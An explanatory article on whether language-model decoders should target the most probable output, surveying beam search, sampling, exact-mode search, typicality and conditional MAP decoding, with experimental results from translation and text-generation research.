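# Is the most probable output the right target for a language model? Sequence probability and the alternatives to it

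## How a language model scores an output, and what a decoder maximises

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, including a blank reply. A second procedure, the decoder, uses these probabilities to produce a single answer. Many decoders search for the output with the highest probability, but in machine translation and story writing, a more thorough search has often produced worse text. This raises the question of whether the most probable output is the right target for a decoder and, if not, what should replace it.

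### From the next token to the whole output

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, producing positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers form the next-token distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next, given the prompt and everything generated so far.

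The probability of a whole output follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and an output y made of the tokens y₁ to y_T,

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

This product is the sequence probability. One token in the vocabulary marks the end of the text, and generation stops when it appears. Its probability is multiplied in like any other token's, so stopping lowers an output's probability just as each word does. Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.5, then "cat" 0.2, then "slept" 0.3, then the end-of-text token 0.4. The sequence probability of "The cat slept" is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012. An empty output has the end-of-text token as its first token.

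Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so in practice people add their logarithms instead. The negative log-probability of a token, given what precedes it, is its surprisal, and the log-probability of an output is minus the sum of its surprisals. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that a softmax never yields a probability of exactly 1, so each added token strictly lowers the log-probability. If each token has a probability of 0.9, which would make the text very predictable, ten tokens have a probability of about 0.35 and a hundred tokens about 0.00003, so two equally good answers can differ in probability by a factor of thousands because one is longer.

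A longer complete output can be more probable than a shorter one. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of only 0.001 after "The cat", then the complete output "The cat" has probability 0.0001, far below the 0.012 of the full sentence. Problems arise when the model gives stopping slightly too much probability. Stahlberg (2019), in *Neural Machine Translation*, gives the example of a model translating "Her husband is a former Tory councillor" into German. After "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat", the word "der", which leads on to "der Tory", is more probable than a full stop. But the sentence that stops there has a higher total probability, even though it omits the husband's party.

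### The decoders

The single output with the highest sequence probability is the mode, and maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding returns it or tries to:

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | x).

The name "MAP decoding" comes from Bayesian statistics, though Eikema and Aziz (2020) note in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that it is a convention here, since a translation model has no prior over sentences to update. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, still equates decoding with selecting the most probable sequence. Listing every candidate is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more outputs of twenty tokens or fewer than there are atoms in the observable universe. Decoders therefore approximate the most probable sequence or pursue a different objective.

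Greedy search looks for the most probable text with little computation by taking the most probable token at every step. It can miss because, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, choosing the mode of each next-token distribution need not lead to the mode of the distribution over whole texts. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.2 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy search chooses A, so its text has probability at most 0.12, while the best text starting with B has probability 0.36.

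Beam search also seeks the mode, but it considers more candidates than greedy search. It keeps the k most probable partial outputs, extends each by every token in the vocabulary, and keeps the k most probable results. In the example above, a beam width of 2 is enough to find the output with probability 0.36. A width of 1 is greedy search, and an unlimited width returns the mode itself (Zenn and Geiping, 2026, *When are likely answers right?*). Widths in between don't guarantee finding the mode. Stahlberg warns that beam search can even return a less probable output than greedy search, because a path that looks probable early may require improbable tokens later.

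Plain sampling, or ancestral sampling, draws each next token at random according to its probability and continues until it draws the end-of-text token. Over many runs, each output appears as often as its sequence probability implies, so the method does not search for the mode. Its weakness is what *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) calls the unreliable tail, which consists of tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together turn up too often. If bad tokens hold 1% of the probability at each step, a text of 200 tokens has only about a 13% chance of avoiding them all. Samples can still be used to search for the mode. Best-of-N with sequence probability as the score draws N outputs and returns the most probable one.

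Temperature, τ, controls how random the sampling is. The decoder divides every logit by τ before the softmax, which is equivalent to raising each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling. At τ = 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As τ approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy search. At ordinary settings, it favours probable tokens one step at a time, which Zenn and Geiping distinguish from methods that target probable whole sequences.

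Top-k and top-p sampling draw only from the most probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable. Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.8, the distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 loses its last token. Both methods rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1 before sampling. The top-p set is larger where many tokens are plausible and smaller where one is nearly certain, whereas top-k always keeps the same number. Neither method searches for the most probable output, except that top-k with k = 1 is greedy search.

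Users of some leading commercial models can no longer choose among these settings. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything but the default. Google ignores all three from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and plans to reject them in future models. Researchers who want to compare decoders therefore need models whose next-token probabilities they can access.

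### What counts as a good output

None of these procedures measures how good an output is for its purpose. That requires a separate number, the utility, which may come from a person, a metric or an automatic checker. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) starts from the premise that a user has some measure of what is acceptable, that nobody can write it down exactly, and that every generation method optimises a proxy for it. The model's own probability is one such proxy.

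In translation research, a utility function usually compares a candidate with a reference, a translation taken to be correct. Eikema and Aziz observe that MAP decoding amounts to using a utility of 1 if the candidate matches the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. This is reasonable for a question like "What is 7 × 8?", where a number is the whole answer, but strange for a sentence with dozens of equally good translations, because a perfect paraphrase scores 0, the same as gibberish.

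Four kinds of measurement stand in for utility in most of the experiments on decoding.

- BLEU scores a translation by how many of its short word sequences also occur in a human reference translation, with a deduction for translations that are too short.
- Learned translation metrics are neural networks whose developers train them to predict the quality ratings that people would give.
- Human preference is the share of comparisons in which people choose one output over another for the same prompt.
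- Accuracy on checkable answers is the share of prompts for which the final answer matches a known solution, as in the mathematics benchmark MATH500, or the program passes its tests, as in the coding benchmark HumanEval.

The four measures suit different uses. BLEU works on whole test sets but is unreliable on single sentences, so Eikema and Aziz used METEOR, another metric that compares a translation with a reference, to score translations one by one. BLEU can also give a low score to a good translation that shares few words with its reference. Accuracy is the most reliable of the four, but it applies only to tasks with checkable answers, and it doesn't measure whether the explanation behind an answer was clear.

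### Search, model and objective

When a decoder returns a bad output, the fault can lie in three places.

A search error occurs when the decoder does not find the output that its own objective ranks highest. Stahlberg and Byrne count a sentence as a search error whenever the decoder misses the best score available under the model. This definition ignores quality, so a search error can produce a better output than the highest-scoring one. In their exact search on a translation model, the highest-scoring output was often an empty translation.

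A bad output may be due to a model error, which means the model gave it a higher probability than a better output, as in the German example that dropped the Tory party. Better search can't fix this, and a wider beam only makes the decoder more likely to find the bad output.

Alternatively, the objective may be wrong. Even if the model's probabilities accurately estimate what people would write and the search is perfect, the most probable output may still be a poor choice, because the most common single output is not necessarily the most useful.

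Keeping these apart helps researchers decide what to work on. *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017), a study of machine translation, argues that many search errors would be a reason to work on better search algorithms, while few would be a reason to work on the model. If the objective is at fault, both the search and the model can improve without making the text any better.

### An example with 49 outputs

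A small invented example shows how the three can differ. Suppose a model translating a sentence gives non-zero probability to only 49 outputs. One is the empty output, with probability 0.04. The other 48 are good paraphrases of one another, with probability 0.02 each, or 0.96 in total.

Exact search compares the 49 sequence probabilities and returns the empty output, since 0.04 is the largest.

Greedy search doesn't compare those 49 sequence probabilities. It chooses the most probable token at each step, and at the first step, paraphrases that begin with the same word pool their probability. Suppose one word begins 12 of the paraphrases and four other words begin 9 each. The first word then has probability 12 × 0.02 = 0.24, each of the other four has 0.18, and the end-of-text token has 0.04. Greedy search chooses the word with 0.24, which rules out the empty output, and goes on to return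 a good paraphrase with a sequence probability of 0.02. This is by definition a search error, because the empty output is twice as probable, but the paraphrase is the better translation by any sensible utility.

With beam search, the result depends on the beam width. The end-of-text token ranks sixth at the first step, so the search keeps it only if the width is at least six. If the decoder sets finished outputs aside and compares them at the end, as many implementations do, it then returns the empty output.

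| Decoder | What it returns | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact search | The empty output | 0.04 |
| Greedy search | A good paraphrase | 0.02 |
| Beam search, width 2 to 5 | A good paraphrase | 0.02 |
| Beam search, width 6 or more | The empty output | 0.04 |
| Plain sampling | A good paraphrase 96% of the time | 0.02, or 0.04 when empty |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.9 | A good paraphrase | 0.02 |

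Someone who used only greedy search on this model would see nothing wrong with it. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) raises this concern about the usual way of testing translation systems, where a heuristic decoder's search errors can hide large errors in the model.

It is less clear that the model needs fixing. Ranking the empty output above 48 better ones is a model error. But suppose that 4% of the translations in the training data were blank, and that the rest were spread evenly over the 48 phrasings. The model's probabilities would then describe its data exactly, and more training on the same data would not change them. They would also contain the information a decoder needs, because 96% of the probability lies on good translations. MAP decoding does not use this information. It compares outputs one at a time, so a paraphrase's score is not raised by the 47 others with the same meaning.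 Stahlberg and Byrne treat empty translations as a failure of the model. Eikema and Aziz attribute much of the problem to the decision rule, and argue for choosing by expected utility instead.

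## The case that the most probable output is the wrong target

The case against MAP decoding began in 2017 with an observation about beam search in machine translation and grew over the next few years into an argument about probability distributions in general. It makes two claims, which rest on different evidence: that the modes of existing models are bad outputs, and that the mode would be a bad output even if the model were perfect.

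### Wider beams and worse translations

In the statistical systems that preceded neural machine translation, widening the beam in beam search usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this no longer held for neural systems. They tested increasingly wide beams on the University of Edinburgh's neural systems for eight language pairs. BLEU rose at first and then fell in almost every case, mainly because wide beams returned shorter translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Length normalisation, which divides an output's log-probability by its length, raised the best score for five of the eight pairs and moved most of the best widths to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped at wider beams.

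*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the effect a name a year later. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), a Russian–English system scored more than 20 BLEU points lower with a beam of 1,000 than with a beam of 10. With the wider beam, its output had less than a third as many words as the correct translations, and 37.3% of its outputs were empty. Adding a bonus for each word, tuned at that width, raised the score to 0.8 BLEU above that of the uncorrected beam of 10, so most of the collapse was due to length. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites work that found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation.

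*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) describes a similar effect in large language models. Beam search picks the candidate with the highest score, so when scores are noisy, it often picks one whose score is too high by chance. A wider beam compares more candidates, which makes such a score more likely. The paper treats perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal per token, as a noisy score, and the score from a reward model that evaluates reasoning steps as a much less noisy one.

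Beam search only approximates the mode, however, so the true mode could be an excellent translation that even a beam of 1,000 missed. Ruling that out required finding the exact mode.

### Finding the mode exactly

Stahlberg and Byrne did so in 2019. Their method relies on the fact that every added token lowers the log-probability.

1. Run ordinary beam search and record the log-probability of its output, say −9. The mode must score at least that much.
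2. Start again from an empty text and add one token at a time, following each branch to its end before trying the next. At every step, try the end-of-text token first.
3. After each token, compare the running log-probability with the record. If it has fallen below −9, discard the partial translation and everything that could follow it, since no continuation can climb back.
4. When a complete translation beats the record, its log-probability becomes the new record, and the search can discard later branches sooner.
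5. When no branches remain, the translation that holds the record is the mode.

The search tries the end-of-text token first, so it scores the empty translation almost at once. If that translation has a log-probability of −8, the search can immediately discard the many partial translations that fall below −8. This pruning makes exact search feasible even though there are far too many possible translations to list, but the search is still too slow for everyday use.

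They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English–German model, and compared it with the usual decoders.

| Search | Search errors | Empty outputs | Output length relative to reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0.0% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 57.7% | 0.0% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0.0% | 51.8% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search avoided returning the empty translation only because it failed to find it. Widening the beam from 10 to 100 took ten times as long but lowered the search-error rate only to 53.6%. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that the decoders in daily use needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", which they called highly unsatisfactory.

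The result also held for other networks. An older recurrent model had empty modes for 47.7% of the sentences, and a convolutional one for 41.2%. A larger model of the same type as the original, which had been a strong competition entry, had them for 25.8%. This sizeable improvement suggests that better models have better modes, at least up to a point. Sentence length mattered more. In the main experiment, the mode was empty for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

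Stahlberg and Byrne then required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. This ruled out the empty output, but many of the new most probable translations were nearly as bad, at only 0.3 to 0.5 times the length of the source. Next they fixed the length exactly. When translations had to be as long as the ones beam search had found, the most probable ones scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. When they had to be as long as the human reference, the score was 37.9. With length normalisation, exact search produced translations of about the right length but scored 36.4, still below plain beam search.

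They concluded that the model has a built-in bias towards short outputs, which a length rule cannot fix. But when the length was right, the most probable translation was at least as good as beam search's, so this model's most probable outputs were bad mainly because they were short. These results cover only the 48.3% of the test set on which the slower constrained search could finish. Those sentences were probably easier, since beam search scored 37.0 on them and 30.3 on the full set.

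All of this is strong evidence that the most probable outputs of the 2019 translation models were bad. It doesn't show whether the problem was the models or the decision to search for their most probable outputs.

### How little the mode represents

In 2020, Eikema and Aziz argued that researchers had been blaming the model for properties of a single output, the most probable one. That output can be short even if the model doesn't underestimate the length of translations overall, just as the most common income in a country can be lower than the average. They proposed judging a model by drawing samples from it and checking whether these resemble real translations.

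They trained models to translate between English and German, with 5.9 million sentence pairs, and between English and Sinhala or Nepali, with far fewer. On held-out sentences, they compared the human translations, plain samples and beam search outputs on length, word frequencies, pairs of adjacent words, and ordered pairs of words that need not be adjacent. The samples came reasonably close to the human translations. The beam search outputs were usually too short, and on nearly every measure they agreed least with the training data. If the model had learned length badly, its samples should have been too short as well.

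Next they measured how widely the models spread their probability. For each sentence they drew 1,000 samples and added up the probabilities of the distinct translations. On held-out data, these covered on average between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the language pair. On the standard test sets, which differed more from the training data, the figure was between 6.9% and 9.1% for German and English and under 1% for the other pairs. For many test sentences, including more than 84% of those in three of the four low-resource directions, all 1,000 samples were different.

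Beam search outputs were also often rare. On the low-resource test sets, the beam search output was among the 1,000 samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of sentences. The empty translation, which Stahlberg and Byrne had so often found to be the mode, appeared at least once for 7.2% to 29.1% of held-out sentences, and for those sentences it made up about 1.2 of every 1,000 samples. Across all the held-out samples, roughly one in 3,000 to 12,000 was empty. Eikema and Aziz concluded that the most probable translations hold so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary".

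The mode can be arbitrary without being bad. If a model spreads its probability over a million good translations, its mode may be a good translation despite holding very little probability. But when the mode's probability is this low, nearly all of the model's information about translation lies outside it, and a tiny amount of misplaced probability is enough to determine which output is most probable.

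A single sample can be a poor translation even when the samples are good in the aggregate. On the German–English test sets, in both directions, beam search averaged 37.1 on METEOR and a single sample averaged 23.6. But when Eikema and Aziz used the human reference to pick the best of a small set of samples, they needed at most 25 samples to beat beam search in the language pairs where they compared the two, and often only 5 to 10. A real decoder has no reference, so this result is an upper bound on what choosing among samples could achieve.

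### Why the most probable sequence almost never occurs

Eikema and Aziz link the rarity of the mode to typicality, an idea from information theory that is easiest to see with a biased coin. Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times, and it lands heads with probability 0.6 on each toss. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is more likely than tails on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. A particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails has a probability of about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, roughly 11 million times smaller.

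Yet the most probable sequence, 100 heads, is a poor guide to what the coin does. Nobody will ever see it, while results near 60 heads are routine, because only one sequence has 100 heads and about 1.4 × 10²⁸ sequences have exactly 60. The sequences with exactly 60 heads have a combined probability of about 8%, and all those with between 50 and 70 heads have about 97%.

Surprisal makes this precise. The entropy H of a distribution is its average surprisal, which for this coin is 0.971 bits per toss. A sequence of N symbols is typical, within a tolerance ε, if

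2^(−N(H + ε)) ≤ p(sequence) ≤ 2^(−N(H − ε)),

or in other words, if its average surprisal per symbol is within ε of H. A sequence with 60 heads averages exactly 0.971 bits. The all-heads sequence averages only 0.737, so with any tolerance below 0.234 it is not typical. As sequences get longer, the typical ones take up nearly all of the probability.

Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Typical Decoding for Natural Language Generation*, applied the idea to text. The most probable text, like the run of heads, often carries too little information to be typical. They warn that the formal definition does not strictly apply to language models, because it assumes a process that goes on indefinitely with stable statistics, whereas a language model can stop and can condition on everything it has written. They therefore tested a local version, in which each word a human writes should have a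 surprisal close to the entropy of the next-token distribution at that position. In human texts from three tasks, the differences between surprisal and entropy clustered around zero. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, proved that as a language model's generated text gets longer, its average surprisal converges to the average entropy of the next-token distributions along the way.

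Typicality explains why a mode can look so unlike both the model's samples and human writing, but it doesn't show that the mode is worse. Someone paid a pound for each head would prefer the all-heads sequence. The argument counts against the mode when a text becomes more probable by losing something readers want, such as detail or variety. It also applies to perfect models, since the coin's probabilities in the example contain no error.

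### One answer in many wordings

A correct answer can also have a low probability because the model divides probability among several ways of saying it. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studied this problem in multiple-choice questions, which people often have a language model answer by scoring each option and taking the most probable. One question asks what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". The right choice is "Whirlpool bath", but the model also gives probability to "Bathtub", "A bathtub" and other good answers that are not on the list, which leaves less for the rare phrase "Whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

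Their correction divides the probability of each answer given the question by its probability after a generic prompt such as "the answer is:", so a rare phrase is no longer penalized merely for being rare. This score came first or tied for first on 62.5% to 86.7% of 16 test sets, depending on the size of the model. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on the science questions of OpenBookQA rose from 33.2% to 58.0%. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%.

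One experiment removed the competition between different wordings by reversing a set of cause-and-effect questions. In the original form, the model scored different endings to "The bar closed because", such as "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed form, it scored the same words, "the bar closed", after each possible cause. The original form gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, which made the first about 55 times as probable although the two mean nearly the same. In the reversed form, "the bar closed" had a log-probability of about −12 after either one. The effect was less clear over the whole test. Choosing by plain probability did better in the reversed form for four of the eight models, equally well for one and worse for three, including the largest. Reversal also made some sentences less natural, which may have hidden part of the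 gain.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition from unlisted strings cannot change the model's choice if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. If the options have 0.55 and 0.20 and everything else has 0.25, giving all of that 0.25 to the second option would raise it only to 0.45.

When a model writes its own answer, it can say "Bathtub", and competition among correct wordings is harmless as long as one of them wins. The competition does harm when a bad answer has fewer wordings, as in the example with 49 outputs, where the empty output was more probable than each of the 48 good paraphrases. Generic replies can easily win this way, and Holtzman and colleagues note in *Surface Form Competition* that "I don't know" often receives a high probability. This can happen even when the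 model is right about how people write.

### Where human ratings turn

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured the point at which probability and quality diverge for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it the first 20 words of a text and had it continue for exactly 30 tokens, so that differences in length could not affect the result. They then chose 100 continuations across a wide range of sequence probabilities, and 146 paid raters judged their quality.

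Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09, which corresponds to an average token probability of about 0.14, and then fell. Zhang and colleagues called this decline the likelihood trap. For one prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while a continuation at −14 soon began to repeat the prompt word for word.

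Plain sampling almost never produces outputs beyond the turning point, because they held less than 0.5% of the probability, but maximisation leads directly to them. The evidence comes from one fairly small model, and 100 texts are too few to locate the turning point precisely. The turning point also differs between prompts. For some of them, a cut-off at −58.09 would have discarded nearly half of the samples.

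Even below the turning point, sequence probability did not capture everything that raters cared about. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that discarded outputs beyond the cut-off and favoured the more probable of the rest. Raters liked its outputs less than those from temperature, top-k and top-p sampling. When two texts had the same sequence probability, raters preferred the one sampled at a temperature of 0.7 to a plain sample. The study did not look for the cause of the trap, so its results support the claim for existing models but don't show whether it holds for perfect ones. In 2026, Zenn and Geiping re-examined the relation between probability and correctness with much newer models.

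### Repetition in open-ended text

In stories and articles, the usual problem with the most probable output is repetition. In the 2019 paper that introduced nucleus sampling, Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web pages for up to 200 tokens, and generated 5,000 passages with each decoder. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

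| Source of the text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy search | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

A perplexity of 12.38 means that the next token was, on average, as hard for the model to predict as a choice among about 12 equally probable tokens. Beam search text has a perplexity of 1.48, so nearly every token was predictable. Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Wider beams were less repetitive by this count, but largely because their outputs were shorter. At widths of 64 and above, GPT-2 stopped immediately after the prompt.

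A search error cannot explain this, since beam search had found texts far more probable than the human ones. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that the cause is language itself. People avoid stating the obvious, so human text regularly moves to less predictable and more informative words, and training larger models on the same objective would not make the most predictable text good. This claim would apply even to a perfect model, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the rising probability of a repeated phrase could be an error in GPT-2. However, plain samples were repetitive about as rarely as human text, so GPT-2 did not greatly overestimate how often people repeat themselves, and maximisation selected loops that were rare under the model.

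This evidence is from 2019, but in their 2026 survey Wang and colleagues still consider beam search a good choice for translation and summarisation, where output length is fairly predictable, and a poor one for dialogue and stories.

### Whether a perfect model would have a good mode

The clearest argument about perfect models came in 2023 from defenders of MAP decoding. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a task with M equally probable good outputs. Noise in the training data replaces a small share ε of the examples with one of ten bad outputs, chosen at random. A model that learns this data perfectly gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/M and each bad output ε/10. The mode is therefore bad whenever

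ε > 10/(M + 10).

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the noise would have to affect more than a third of the examples to make the most probable output bad. For the abstract of a scientific paper, which someone could write in perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ good ways, the threshold is about 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion is far above that threshold, so it would make a perfect model's most probable output bad, although sampling from that model would produce a bad output only once in a trillion tries.

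Empty translations fit this account well. There is only one empty output, while the number of good translations grows rapidly with sentence length. In a Chinese–English model, Yoshida and colleagues found that longer sentences had empty modes more often. The probability of an empty translation fell with length, but more slowly than the probability of the most likely non-empty translation. They also found empty modes in much larger LLaMA models.

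The calculation depends on the noise. If the data were clean and every good output equally probable, the mode would be one of the good outputs. But large collections of text are never that clean, and a small error in the model has the same effect as noise in the data. This partly settles Stahlberg and Byrne's disagreement with Eikema and Aziz. One empty translation in several thousand samples is an error that one could fairly attribute to the model. But to make MAP decoding safe on long outputs, training would have to reduce the probability of such errors to something like 10⁻³⁰, which no realistic improvement will do.

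It also follows that the mode should be fine where there are few good outputs, which Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) had already tested in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*. They trained the same kind of network to translate and to correct grammatical errors, a task in which human answers differ much less from one another. In translation, BLEU peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply, and even a width of 500 missed the mode for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, quality levelled off at a width of about 10, and wider beams made no search errors. The mode was not arbitrary in this task, since it held 40% of the probability on average.

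## The case for keeping maximum probability and repairing the distribution

Yoshida and colleagues agree that the modes of existing models are often bad, but they would still maximise probability. If a few bad outputs rank above many good ones, a decoder can exclude the bad ones and maximise probability over the rest. Other researchers also keep this objective, but they train the model to give better outputs higher probability than worse ones.

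### Which noise harms which decoder

The previous section's noise calculation, which assumed ten bad outputs, has a general form. With M equally probable good outputs and K equally probable bad ones, a bad output is the mode when the share of noise in the data, ε, satisfies

ε > K/(M + K).

The variety of the noise therefore matters as much as its amount. If the bad outputs were as varied as the good ones, so that K = M, more than half of the data would have to be noisy before a bad output became the mode. Bad outputs with little variety are more dangerous, and Yoshida and colleagues call them low-entropy distractors. Blank replies and copies of the input are typical examples, because there is only one of each per input.

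Varied noise has the opposite effect, harming samples but not the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a 10% chance of being misspelled. A perfect model of this collection writes stories with ten errors on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is the chance that all 100 words are wrong.) But at every word the correct spelling has a probability of 0.9 and all the misspellings together have 0.1, so replacing a correct word with a misspelled one divides the story's probability by at least nine. The mode is therefore a story without errors.

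Top-k, top-p and low temperatures already protect samplers from the kind of noise that affects them, by removing or shrinking the tail of improbable tokens. Decoders that search for the most probable output have mainly had length normalisation, which only helps when the bad output is short. Suppose a translation model copies the source sentence one time in a billion. For a long enough sentence, the copy is more probable than any single translation. Length normalisation hardly changes this ranking, because the copy is about as long as a translation.

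Yoshida and colleagues propose searching for a conditional mode instead:

ŷ = argmax over y of p(y | x, A(y) = a),

where A is some attribute of the output, such as its length or whether it is degenerate. In the example with 49 outputs, conditioning on "not empty" removes the blank and raises each paraphrase from 0.02 to about 0.021. Every candidate for the mode is then a good translation. The proposal depends on what lies beneath the first bad output, because if excluding blanks only uncovered endless repetition, and excluding repetition uncovered something else, conditioning would achieve little.

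### The exact modes of larger models

To find out, Yoshida and colleagues ran Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search on five models, reducing its memory use so that a 7-billion-parameter model fitted on one graphics processor. The models included LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta trained only to predict text, and Alpaca and Guanaco, versions of it that other researchers fine-tuned to follow instructions and chat.

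| Model | Inputs | Empty modes |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese–English | News sentences | 57.7% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters), fine-tuned on short stories | 1,571 stories lacking their last sentence | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 1,000 instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca | The same instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco | The same instructions | 7.7% |

Fine-tuning reduced the average probability of a blank reply from about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ in LLaMA to 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in Guanaco, as expected, since every instruction in the training data has a full reply. But a blank was still Guanaco's most probable reply to one instruction in 13. These were mostly open-ended requests, while the instructions for which LLaMA had a non-empty mode were mostly factual questions with a single answer. This fits the formula, in which the threshold falls as the number of good answers grows.

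The larger models also had bad modes that were not blank, so a rule about length would not catch all of them. Alpaca's mode was the string "<nooutput>" for 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt, and LLaMA's often repeated the prompt.

The noise explanation fits the story model poorly, because that model gave a blank ending a probability of four or five in 10,000 even though its fine-tuning data were much cleaner than translation data. Yoshida and colleagues attribute this to model error, and suspect that fine-tuning had not fully overwritten GPT-2's earlier estimates of where texts end. Noise alone can give even a perfect model a bad mode, but real models also have bad modes for other reasons.

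### Modes of a fixed length

Yoshida and colleagues next searched the translation and story models for the most probable output of an exact length. For one Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, the most probable output of any length is blank, with a log-probability of −7.91. The most probable 4-token output is "Four people died", at −9.22, and the most probable 12-token output is "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. The 12-token output is a good translation, and the blank is only about five times as probable.

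Modes that were too short for their content tended to break off, but longer ones were usually fluent and on topic, and they became more detailed as the length grew. All 30 randomly chosen story endings that Yoshida and colleagues printed were grammatical and relevant. On BLEURT, a learned translation metric, the translation model's modes scored 27.7 without a length condition and 47.9 at 12 tokens. There were exceptions, such as a 10-token mode that ends "were discussed when we".

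Together with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that modes of the right length scored at least as well as beam search, this is good evidence that translation models have decent modes among outputs of the right length, even when the most probable output overall is blank. The evidence for longer text is much weaker. Exact search with a fixed length is so slow that Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens, and by their own argument short outputs are the easy case because they have the fewest good alternatives. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2, every continuation had exactly 30 tokens and the most probable ones were still repetitive, so a decoder for open-ended writing would have to condition on more than length.

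### Conditional beam search

For realistic lengths and for other kinds of failure, Yoshida and colleagues adapted beam search. Ordinary beam search ranks a partial output y₁…y_t by its log-probability,

S = Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

Conditional search needs the same sum with every term conditioned on the attribute a. Bayes' rule rewrites each of these conditional probabilities as

p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁, a) = p(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) × p(a | x, y₁…yᵢ) / p(a | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁).

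When the decoder adds up the logarithms, the numerator of the last fraction at one step cancels the denominator at the next. Only the final numerator and the first denominator, p(a | x), survive. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cannot affect the ranking, and dropping it leaves

S′ = S + log p(a | x, y₁…y_t).

The second term is the log of the probability that the finished output will have the attribute, given the output so far. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a trained classifier estimates it. Suppose one partial output has a log-probability of −6 but only a 1% chance of ending up with the attribute, and another has −8 and a 50% chance. Their scores are −10.6 and −8.7, so the search ranks the second higher. Because of the cancellation, only the classifier's latest estimate affects the score, so its earlier mistakes don't accumulate. Decoders that add a reward to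 log-probability use a similar sum, but here both terms are log-probabilities and the derivation fixes their weights.

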